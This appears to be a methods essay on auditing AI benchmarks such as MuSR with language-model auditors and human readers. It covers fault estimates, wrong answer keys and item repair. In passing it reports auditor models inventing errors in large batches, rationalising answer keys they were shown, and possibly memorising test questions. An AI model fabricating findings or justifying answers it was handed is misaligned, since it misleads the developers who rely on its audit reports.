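*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the fault lists for BixBench and ScienceAgentBench, and describes an auditing system called BenchGuard. BenchGuard gives a language model everything about a task in one prompt. The model has to examine the reference solution, the grading code, the instructions and the software environment in turn, and then merge overlapping findings. Two findings count as the same fault if one fix would resolve both. The model gives each finding a confidence score and leaves out any it scores below 0.3.

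Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard with five models: two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. In ScienceAgentBench, which nine subject experts had helped to validate, they found 12 faults that its developers then confirmed. One task requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a chemical notation, but the grading code checks for the drugs' ordinary names, so a correct answer fails. In another, the instructions name one data file but the reference solution reads a different one.

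These cases show that models can find faults that experts missed, but they can't measure recall, because the list of faults contains only those the audits found. Auto Benchmark Audit's 83.3% on ScienceAgentBench has the same limitation, because it is the share of BenchGuard's discoveries that Auto Benchmark Audit found again, using a model that BenchGuard had also used.

BixBench gives a fairer test because experts had independently corrected its 24 faults. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 of them (54.2%). Together, the five models found 20 (83.3%), but they produced 383 findings to read, compared with 66 from Opus alone. Requiring three models to agree would shorten the list but reduce recall to 11 of 24.

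Tu and colleagues also spent less than an hour sorting the 272 findings that matched nothing on the experts' list. Most were general complaints about the grading or objections to defensible scientific choices. Only 24 looked like serious inconsistencies, and removing duplicates left five. In one, the reference program silently drops two samples that the task never mentions. All five models noticed this, but the experts had not recorded it.

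The usual precision figures leave out false alarms on tasks with no listed fault. On tasks with a listed fault, 68% of Opus's findings matched the list at least partly. Across all 50 tasks, only 21 of its 66 findings did (32%), or 26 (39%) if we add the serious inconsistencies it found. A developer who audits a whole benchmark should expect precision closer to these lower figures.

The audits are cheap. Running all five BenchGuard models on 50 tasks cost less than $15 in total. Auto Benchmark Audit costs about 60 cents per task, and at that rate auditing MuSR's 756 items would cost roughly $450.

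### From flags to an estimate of faults

A count of flags is too high because some flags are wrong, and too low because the auditor misses some faults. If we know its precision and recall, we can correct for both. Multiplying the flags by precision gives the number of real faults among them. Those are only the share of all faults given by recall, so dividing by recall gives the total:

true faults ≈ flags × precision ÷ recall

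Suppose an auditor flags 60 of MuSR's 250 mysteries. Readers check a random sample of the flags and find that half are real faults, a precision of 50%. The developer also plants 40 faults in other mysteries, and the auditor catches 30 of them, a recall of 75%. The estimated total is 60 × 0.50 ÷ 0.75 = 40 faulty mysteries, or 16%. With only 40 planted faults, the true recall could be from about 60% to 86%, so the total could be from about 35 to 50 even if the precision is exactly 50%.

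The correction rests on four assumptions:

- Flags, precision and recall all count faulty items, using the same definition of a fault.
- The same auditor, with the same instructions, produced all three numbers.
- The flags that people checked are a random sample.
- The faults used to measure recall are as hard to find as the unknown ones.

The last assumption, that the auditor catches natural faults at the same rate as planted ones, is the most doubtful. Suppose the auditor catches 75% of planted faults and finds 30 natural ones. The estimated total is then 40, but if it catches only half of natural faults, the true total is 60.

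Auto Benchmark Audit's published figures don't meet several of these assumptions, so the estimate depends on which precision and recall are used. Adjusting the headline figure of 25.7% by the precision and recall from ScienceAgentBench gives 12.6%, and using those from Terminal-Bench 2 gives 22.5%. Combining the 73% precision from the hand check with Terminal-Bench 2's recall gives 28.1%. The true share of tasks with a major fault could therefore be about half the headline figure or slightly more than the headline figure.

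### Auditing a story

An auditor of MuSR could check each story against its hidden reasoning tree, which most benchmarks lack. An audit of one mystery could go like this:

1. The auditor reads only the story and the question, picks a suspect, and quotes its evidence for each suspect's means, motive and opportunity.
2. It then receives the answer key and the tree, and compares its reasoning with the tree's, point by point.
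3. It looks for each leaf fact in the story and lists any that are missing.
4. It lists statements in the story that contradict each other.
5. It writes the best case it can for the other suspect.
6. It grades the severity of each fault and suggests a fix.

One proposal is to have the auditor solve each item before seeing the answer key. Auto Benchmark Audit and BenchGuard both give the auditor the recorded answer or the reference solution from the start, and a model that has already seen the answer may find a way to justify it even if it is wrong.

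Comparing a model's reasoning as well as its answer with the benchmark's prevents some false alarms. In one MuSR mystery, somebody poisons a man named Murray with bleach, which both suspects could get. The answer key names Gloria, who has a motive because Murray leaked her choreography to a rival troupe. Kimi K3 accused the other suspect, a coach named Chris. The story mentions a three-year-old report about a player who accidentally swallowed cleaning fluid, and Kimi supposed that Murray might have used the report to expose or blackmail Chris. As Wang and Zang point out, the story contains no such threat. An audit that compared only the answers would flag this item, but comparing the reasoning too would show that the disagreement comes from a motive the story doesn't support, so the key would be kept.

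Wang and Zang's own system, which judges the three criteria separately, is the closest precedent for this step. It chose Gloria, and motive accounted for about 82% of her lead. The system was never given the hidden tree, so the comparison with the tree is also a proposal.

The search for missing facts has better support, since Sprague and colleagues used GPT-4 in a similar way to measure fact recall. An improved version would require the model to support each fact with a quotation, which a simple program could look up in the story. Φ could then show whether a missing fact changes the answer.

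*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that searches for contradictions by extracting passages likely to conflict, such as those about times or characters' abilities, and comparing them in pairs. For each contradiction, it records the reasoning, exact quotations and their positions. This method should catch the conflict between the records and Mackenzie's admission in the nunchaku case.

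Estimates of how common contradictions are can vary widely between checkers, however. Li and colleagues found 0.09 per story in GPT-4o's stories, which averaged 1,241 words. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) used a different checker on GPT-4o's summaries of fairy tales, which were roughly 1,000 words each. It flagged 45% of the summaries and 31% of the original tales. Summarising may cause more contradictions than free writing, but false alarms probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. Models in the second study often misclassified a character's bluff as a contradiction, which would be a serious weakness in an auditor of murder mysteries, where suspects lie.

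Searching for a rival answer is also a proposal, though Land and Bikel did something similar when they had GPT-5.4 read arguments for both answers to a questionable item. A person should judge whether the case for the rival answer is good enough, because a capable model can write a plausible argument for almost anything.

The severity scale needs only a small change. A fault would be major if the answer key is wrong or a second answer is defensible, and minor if the story omits some supporting facts but the key is still correct. The zoo story, which omits both facts about Alex's cleaning, would get a minor flag.

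A model should audit one story at a time. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents and asked a model to find them. It found 50% when it received one document at a time, but only 2.8% in large batches. In the large batches it also invented errors, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the documents. Checking every quotation in the model's report against the documents would have caught this invention.

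### A model checking a model

The obvious objection to using language models as auditors is that it's circular. Whatever in its training text led GPT-4 to write a weak inference may also lead a model trained on similar text to accept it. For example, an auditor might accept the casino mystery's weak evidence against Harry and report no fault, which the developer would then take as evidence that the item is sound.

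Circularity threatens an auditor's recall more than its precision. A person can read a flagged item and reject a bad flag, but nobody rereads the items that the auditor passes.

One option is to use an auditor from a different company than the generator. BenchGuard's results on BixBench suggest that this helps, but less than one might hope, because some faults are hard for every current model. If the five models had missed faults independently, all five would have missed only about 5% of the 24 faults, or about one. Instead, all five failed to exactly identify four of them.

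A better approach is to plant faults in sound items and measure how many the auditor misses. The developer knows where these faults are, so measuring recall doesn't depend on a model's judgments. Ahuja and colleagues planted contradictions in human-written stories. They chose a fact from the opening, had a model rewrite the story as if that fact were false, and joined the original opening to the rest of the rewritten version. People who checked about 300 of these edits accepted only 70% as real contradictions, so planted faults need checking too.

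Ahuja and colleagues then mixed 207 flawed stories with 207 unaltered ones, so guessing would score 50%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified 76% correctly, the same as a group of English students. On longer stories, averaging about 2,700 words, no model scored above 61%. Those models date from early 2025 or before. Current ones are probably much better, but a developer would have to rerun the test to find out.

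Planting faults in MuSR would be easier. A developer could record the wrong suspect as the murderer, delete every sentence that conveys a decisive leaf fact, or give the innocent suspect access to the weapon. Changing the answer key doesn't require a model. The developer should include several kinds of fault, because recall varies by kind. In Parekh and colleagues' test, the model found 75% of absurd insertions but only half of the statements whose meaning had been reversed.

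A language model auditor can miss subtle faults. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) reports that a language model found a planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures came from one medical model, whose planted flaw was the smallest of its kind. Repeated runs on the same medical model always agreed, so the 72 runs count as only 24 independent tests, and the 95% confidence interval for recall is 80% to 99%. Repeated audits of the same altered story are likewise best counted as one test.

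Planted faults are less useful for measuring precision, because an altered item may have other faults. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a test whose early version penalised auditors for reporting a second fault, even though it was real.

Language models have already exposed errors in answer keys that experts wrote. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations collected from physicists. The researchers at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Astra's answers to all of these problems matched the corrected solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

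Because Astra was taking the test rather than auditing it, this is good evidence for having the auditor solve each item before it sees the answer key. But this method, like the analysis of answer patterns, can't expose an error that the model shares with the key. Also, physicists can settle a dispute by redoing the calculation, whereas a dispute about whether Harry had an opportunity depends on what careful readers will accept.

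When a model disagrees with the answer key, someone who can decide which is wrong also has to review the case. The experts in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorted each apparent failure into one of three groups: the model was wrong, the grading program rejected a correct answer, or the problem was defective. They counted a missing assumption as a defect only if the answer depended on it and a reader couldn't infer it. MuSR's developers could apply the same rule to the commonsense facts that its stories leave out.

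The people who decide whether a flagged item is faulty should read the item before they read the auditor's argument. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of 1,047 medical calculation problems by five copies of one auditor, which flagged 279 (26.6%) by a vote of at least four to one. A physician reviewed seven of the flagged problems and agreed with the auditor on all of them. But the physician saw the auditor's critique with each problem, which makes agreement more likely. Even seven independent confirmations would be compatible with a precision as low as 59%.

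## Reading a sample by hand, and what the remaining errors do to a comparison

Answer patterns and AI auditors both flag items that look suspicious, so a developer can't use either to learn how many faults remain among the items that look fine. To find out, people have to read a random sample, work out the answers from the stories alone, and compare them with the key.

Sprague and colleagues did this for MuSR with seven readers. Four had co-written the paper, and three were hired undergraduates who didn't know the datasets. Three people answered each item, using the same prompt as the models. The table shows how often they chose the recorded answer, in percent.

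| Domain | Items read | Lowest reader | Average | Highest reader | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 34 | 88.2 | 92.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Object placements | 40 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Team allocation | 34 | 91.1 | 95.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The readers' majority answer was wrong on two mysteries, two object items and no team items. The best reader across all domains was one of the undergraduates, which suggests that the authors did not do well only because they knew how the stories were built.

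Sprague and colleagues had also tried Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Many workers did very badly in the qualifying rounds, and the researchers suspected that ChatGPT had written many of the justifications they asked for. A human check done this way would be another AI audit, and a worse one, because nobody would know which model had done it or with what instructions.

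### What 34 items can show

Two misses in 34 is 5.9%, but the exact 95% interval for the rate across all the mysteries runs from 0.7% to about 20%. At the upper limit, a sample of 34 would contain two or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time, and at the lower limit it would contain two or more only 2.5% of the time. For the object items, two misses in 40 give an interval from 0.6% to 17%. For team allocation, no misses in 34 give an interval from 0% to about 10%.

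These intervals assume that the items were a random sample and independent. The object questions aren't independent, because MuSR asks several about each story. Wang and Zang count 208 object questions from 52 stories in their test, or four per story. The 40 questions that people read could therefore come from as few as ten stories, so the true interval may be wider.

To rule out a fault rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence, a developer needs a random sample of at least 149 items with no faults. If 2% of a large pool is faulty, the chance that n random items are all sound is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at that size. If one item in the sample is faulty, the developer needs at least 236 items.

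The requirement is lower for a pool of 250, where a 2% rate means exactly five faulty items. Every sound item that somebody reads leaves fewer places for those five to hide. The chance of missing all of them is

(250 − n)/250 × (249 − n)/249 × (248 − n)/248 × (247 − n)/247 × (246 − n)/246

This falls below 5% at n = 112. The adjustment matters much less for a small sample. With 34 clean items out of 250, it lowers the upper limit only from about 10% to 9%.

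Reading every item is also feasible for a benchmark as small as MuSR. Its 756 items contain roughly 550,000 words if each question has its own copy of the story. At 240 words a minute, one person could read them in about 38 hours, although working out the answers would take longer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, advises developers to verify all their items, especially in large or automatically generated sets.

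Some developers have people check every question. For *CogToM* (2026), a test of whether models understand people's minds, 42 trained graduate students took turns annotating the questions in pairs, without seeing each other's answers. When their answers differed from GPT-5.1's, or when they reported a problem with a question, another expert consulted them and revised or discarded it.

### When a reader and the key disagree

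A reader's wrong answer doesn't prove that an item is faulty, because readers make mistakes. Sprague and colleagues attribute many of their readers' errors to inattention, since the majority answer was right more often than the average reader. They don't say whether the four items that the majority got wrong were faulty.

Carelessness could explain even those four. Readers gave eight wrong answers out of 102 on the mysteries. If those errors had fallen at random, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding two or more mysteries that at least two of the three readers got wrong.

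One person's judgments need checking too. *TamilEOT* (2026) is a collection of Tamil telephone speech, labelled by whether the speaker has finished a turn. One person listened to 197 clips to check the labels. In three cases, all seven of the project's labellers agreed with each other and disagreed with the listener, and a second listen showed that the labellers were right.

An item can be flawed even if a reader chooses the recorded answer. When a mystery has two suspects, a reader who finds it ambiguous can match the recorded answer by guessing. If three readers all guess, their majority matches it half the time, so half of such mysteries would pass the check. All three would match it only one time in eight, so disagreement among readers is a better warning sign than the majority vote.

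We can estimate how many MuSR items had such a disagreement. The two mysteries that the majority missed account for four to six of the eight wrong answers. The remaining wrong answers must each be on a separate item, because two on the same item would have made the majority wrong. So between four and six of the 34 mysteries had at least one wrong answer. The same arithmetic gives eight to ten of the 40 object items and five of the 34 team items. These are the items to reread first.

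Three readers can agree on an answer and still miss a second defensible one if nobody asks them about it. *Jev-ToM* (2026), another test of reasoning about minds, had three readers judge possible answers together with the reasons for them. All three endorsed the recorded reason on 75 of 90 questions, but on 30 questions at least one reader endorsed an alternative pair of answer and reason. So on at least 15 questions (75 + 30 − 90), all three endorsed the recorded reason and at least one also endorsed an alternative pair. Some of those pairs may differ from the recorded one only in the reason, which would not make the answer ambiguous.

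MuSR's readers could use a form to record whether the other choice is also defensible, quoting evidence for both choices. Someone would then have to reread the story to settle the disputed items.

### Combining the sample with the flags

A random sample is good for estimating the fault rate but poor at finding the faults. If 20 of 250 mysteries are faulty, a sample of 34 will contain two or three of them on average. Faults are more common among flagged items than in the benchmark as a whole, so reading flagged items is a better way to find faults but a poor way to estimate their rate.

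In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), a study of training an image-reading model on its own failures, the author checked 100 failures and found that the stored label was wrong in 37. The author's answers disagreed with the labels on a much smaller share, 16.6%, of 920 pairs of questions that hadn't been picked for failure.

A fault rate among flagged items can't be applied to the whole benchmark. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models gave the same answer and that answer differed from the key. An automatic verifier then judged 23.8% of the flagged keys wrong and 65.4% correct. The paper declines to extrapolate from these items because they were selected for disagreement between the models and the key.

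A developer can combine the two methods by reading all the flagged items and a random sample of the others:

estimated faults = faults among the flagged items + (number of unflagged items × share of faults in their sample)

Suppose that answer patterns and an AI auditor together flag 50 of the 250 mysteries, and that readers find 20 of those faulty. They also read 60 of the 200 unflagged mysteries and find one faulty. The estimated total is 20 + 200 × 1/60, or about 23 faulty mysteries (9% of the 250). Finding one in 60 is compatible with a fault rate of up to about 9% among the unflagged mysteries, so the total could be from 21 to about 38.

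The readers have now read 110 mysteries and found 21 faults. If they had chosen the 110 at random, they would have found about ten. This method also measures what the auditor misses without planting artificial faults, because the readers look for natural ones among the mysteries it passed.

*TamilEOT* uses the same weighting to estimate how accurate its labels are. Two independent sources of evidence agree on the label for 62.3% of the test clips, and 99.3% of those labels are correct. They disagree on the other 37.7%, and 93.5% of those labels are correct. The weighted average is 97.1%, so a model that scores much higher would have to be reproducing mistakes in the labels.

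Weighting also matters when a developer samples some parts of a benchmark more heavily than others. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. More than 9% of the 5,700 questions had errors. Weighting the subjects by size gives an estimate of 6.49% for the full test.

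### When wrong keys change the ranking

The equation that splits accuracy between sound and faulty items also shows when wrong keys change a ranking. Let f now be the share of wrong keys, with s still the model's success rate on sound items and g the rate at which it matches the wrong keys:

accuracy = (1 − f)s + fg

The following example assumes that 6% of the answer keys are wrong, which is about how often most readers failed to name the recorded murderer. Model A solves 95% of the sound items, and model B solves 90%.

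| Case | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither matches the wrong keys | 89.3% | 84.6% |
| Both match half of them | 92.3% | 87.6% |
| Only B matches them, and always does | 89.3% | 90.6% |

If both models match wrong keys at the same rate, the scores are off but the order is right, and A's lead only shrinks from 5 points to 4.7. In the last case, the worse model wins. In general, B overtakes A when

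g(B) − g(A) > ((1 − f)/f) × (s(A) − s(B))

With 6% of the keys wrong, (1 − f)/f is 15.7. To overcome a real gap of 5 points, B must match the wrong keys 78 percentage points more often than A does, which is unlikely unless B wrote the keys or memorised them. For a gap of 1 point, a difference of 16 points is enough. Wrong keys are therefore a more serious problem the closer the models are in accuracy.

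Models can differ in this way because a model may share the generator's mistakes, as measurements of self-bias show, or may have seen the answer key in training. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. They suggest that the models may have memorised the questions, since good reasoning should not lead to a wrong key.

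Gema and colleagues also give examples of changed rankings, though some are less dramatic than they look. On virology, where 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first when they counted only the sound questions. With only 43 questions left, its score of 93% means 40 correct answers, and three other models tied with it. The models in fifth place scored 91%, or 39 correct answers, one fewer than the leaders.

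A larger test reduces sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the distortion from wrong answer keys if their share stays the same. Many developers account for neither problem. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Fifteen benchmarks after cleaning

Wrong answer keys can also hide real failures. When the best models score 95% on an old test, developers often assume that errors in the test account for the remaining 5%, and they stop using the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues tested this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (February 2025) by cleaning 15 popular benchmarks. They call the cleaned versions platinum benchmarks because a perfect score should be possible.

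They took random subsets of the larger benchmarks and gave each question to several leading models. A person inspected every question that at least one model missed. If only the answer key was wrong, they corrected it. They removed questions that contradicted themselves, had several plausible answers or lacked necessary information. One removed problem starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "each of the twenty stalls".

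They handled one benchmark, a set of questions about images, differently, and relabelled all of it by hand. Across the other 14, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions (10.1%) and corrected the keys of 26 (0.8%). The share of models' apparent errors that came from bad questions or keys varied widely:

| Benchmark | Share of apparent errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Three sets of simple arithmetic problems | 89–93% |
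| SVAMP (word problems) | 77% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 48% |
| High-school mathematics from MMLU | 5% |
| Three logic tests | 0–24% |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 75% |
| Three reading tests | 77–91% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 10% |

On eight of the 14 benchmarks, more than half of the apparent model errors came from flaws in the benchmark. The logic tests had the fewest flaws, which Vendrow and colleagues attribute to the programs that generated them. This is only partly reassuring for MuSR, because GPT-4 writes its stories.

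Models still made real errors on the cleaned GSM8K. All 24 got at least one of the 274 questions wrong, and the worst got 19 wrong. Several failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink", because they interpreted "it" as the pen instead of the coffee.

Removing the faulty questions let the researchers see patterns in the failures that those questions had obscured. When a question asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded a whole number up. In one problem, it correctly calculated that a school trip needed 737 buses, then added one because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this error 20% of the time. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not make the same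 errors.

Vendrow and colleagues treat their fault counts as minimums, since faulty questions that no model missed could have stayed in.

### MuSR scores since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a cleaned version of MuSR, but developers still test models on it. The table compares GPT-4's percentage scores from 2023 with scores published in 2026. In *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. They first asked it to reason step by step, then gave it a library of procedures drawn from its successful attempts. Wang and Zang tested Kimi K3 and their own program-based system.

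| Solver | Mysteries | Objects | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no solved example | 80.4 | 60.9 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4, one solved example | 86.0 | 72.3 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, step by step | 80.0 | 57.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with learned procedures | 86.0 | 75.5 | 76.0 |
| Kimi K3, four solved examples | 84.5 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| Wang and Zang's system | 86.7 | 70.4 | 94.7 |
| Majority of three people | 94.1 | 95.0 | 100.0 |

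The best scores on the object stories have risen by about ten points since 2023, but scores on the mysteries have hardly changed. GPT-4 with one solved example scored 86.0% on the mysteries, and in 2026 three different approaches scored between 84.5% and 86.7%. The studies used different subsets and prompts, and the standard error on 200 mysteries is about 2.5 points, so these results could hide small improvements. Still, models have become much better at reasoning in those three years, and we would expect a plateau at 86% if many of the remaining mysteries were faulty.

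We would also expect this if models kept making the same mistake, such as accusing whoever has the stronger motive. The human scores don't settle the question, because the interval for 32 correct answers on 34 mysteries runs from about 80% to 99%, which includes all the best model scores.

Checking whether different models miss the same mysteries would be an easy first step. If two models each miss 15% of 200 mysteries independently, they should have four or five misses in common. If most of the misses come from a fixed set of faulty or especially misleading items, they should share many more. People could then read the shared misses to find out which items are faulty and which are just misleading.

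Researchers have so far looked at only a few misses, and they assumed each time that the key was right. Wang and Zang say Kimi accused Chris, the coach in the bleach case, because of a blackmail motive that the story doesn't support. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a mystery in which a suspect named Milton owns nunchaku, the murder weapon, and trains regularly in martial arts. The model mentions this evidence and then claims that nothing links Milton to the weapon, which is a reasoning error whether or not the key is right.

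A third case, a murder mystery in *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* (2026), is less clear. Wilhelmina was killed with a crossbow, and the recorded murderer is Nicole, but the model accuses the other suspect, Isabelle. The paper attributes this to a failure of the search method, which it says kept returning to the same line of argument.

In their summary, Isabelle belongs to an archery club and was in the kitchen during the murder, so she had a means and an opportunity. Nicole also had both, since she owns a medieval crossbow and was at the scene all day. The summary gives neither woman an ordinary motive, but it connects Nicole with a series of suspicious deaths. GPT-4 may have meant the deaths as her motive, but a reader could also take them for the irrelevant suspicious fact that MuSR gives its innocent suspects. The answer key may well be correct, but someone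 should check it against the full story before counting the miss as a failure of reasoning.

### Repairing, deleting or replacing an item

A developer who finds a faulty item can correct it, remove it or generate a new one. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a useful way to sort these cases, in which five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each suspect label and said whether the original label, a suggested alternative, both or neither fitted the example. The label could be corrected if a majority chose the alternative, but if a majority chose both, the example had two valid labels and changing the key would have left it ambiguous.

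Repair keeps the item and suits two kinds of fault in MuSR. If the story clearly points to the other suspect, the developer can change the answer key. If the story omits a fact, the developer can put it back, because the reasoning tree still contains it. In the zoo story, two sentences about Alex's middling talent for cleaning would fix this.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that repair can add new errors. Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections with those of Gema and colleagues on 100 mathematics questions that both teams had checked. The teams agreed on all but one, where an expert on Gema's team had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

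A second person should check each proposed correction. For *Physics* (2025), a set of university problems, a checker worked out the answers to 122 problems on which two models agreed with each other but not with the answer key. The checker proposed eight corrections, and a second checker rejected two of them. The developers corrected five of the remaining six problems and removed the sixth because its other parts relied on the same wrong result.

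Deleting faulty items is quicker and reduces precision only slightly. Removing 20 of 250 mysteries increases the standard error by about 4%. But if a developer looks for faults only among the items that a strong model misses, deletion favours that model.

Suppose models A and B are equally good. Each solves 90% of 230 sound mysteries and matches the key on half of 20 ambiguous ones, so both score 86.8%. The developer reads only A's misses and deletes the ten ambiguous mysteries among them. A matches the key on all ten ambiguous mysteries that remain. If B's guesses are independent of A's, B matches the key on about five. A now scores 90.4% and B about 88.3%, although the models are equally good and every deleted mystery was faulty.

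Vendrow and colleagues reduce this bias by inspecting every item that any of their models missed. The bias can still put a later model at a disadvantage, because an ambiguous item stays in the benchmark only if all the earlier models matched the key. A new model that reads the item differently loses a point that none of them lost. Brunello and colleagues avoided favouring any model's reasoning by having reviewers correct the logic problems without seeing the tested models' answers. MuSR's developers could do the same and also review a random sample of the items that every model gets right.

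Checking only the misses also leaves the overall fault rate unknown. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test about long documents, acknowledges this limit. Its search for errors covered questions that one system had answered confidently but was marked wrong on. It also documents about 95 further cases in which a capable system disagreed with the answer key, but leaves those answers unchanged because the key could not be proved wrong.

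Replacement keeps the benchmark at its original size, and MuSR's method makes it easy. If the story left out a fact or added a misleading one, GPT-4 or another model can write a new story from the same tree. If the tree itself is faulty, as in the casino case, a new story would repeat the weak inference, so the tree has to be rebuilt as well. The mystery's partner also needs checking, because the two share most of their trees.

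Replacement items can also be faulty. If 8% of generated mysteries are faulty, 20 replacements will include one or two bad ones on average, so people have to read the replacements too. A newer generator might produce fewer faults, but it could also change the difficulty and give its own developer's models an advantage. Regenerating items until a strong model matches the key will gradually remove the hard items and keep those where the model makes the same mistake as the key.

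For a new release of MuSR, the developer should probably add missing facts, correct clearly wrong keys, and replace items that are ambiguous or have faulty trees. Ambiguous items can stay in the existing set with a "contested" label. The developer should also number the versions, give the reason for each change, and rescore old models on the new version where possible.

None of this has happened yet in the copy of MuSR that Inspect Evals maintains, whose changelog lists no corrections to any item. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026), a public ranking of models in Portuguese, translated all 756 MuSR items into European Portuguese, along with any faults they contain.
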